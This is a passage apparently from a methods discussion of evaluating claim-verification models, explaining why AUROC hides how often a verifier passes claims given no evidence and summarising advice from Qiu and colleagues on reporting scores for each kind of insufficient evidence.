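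The choice of metric also matters. When the X-ray verifier is given no evidence, the right answer is always "not supported", so the natural measure is the share of claims it still passes. Its AUROC of 59.9% does not show that share, because AUROC only compares examples with one another. The F1 and balanced accuracy imply that the verifier passed about 30% of the claims at the threshold used for that condition. The training data had no empty evidence fields, so this was in effect a held-out form of the control, and the verifier handled it less well than the word "collapse" suggests.

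Qiu and colleagues recommend reporting the score for each kind of insufficient evidence, the worst of those scores, and how often the model wrongly answers "supported" or "refuted". They also advise choosing kinds that the system's own search produces. A fact-checker that always retrieves five passages will rarely receive an empty field, but it will often receive a passage about the right person that leaves the claim open. Those passages take the most work to prepare, since someone has to read each one to confirm that it doesn't settle the claim.
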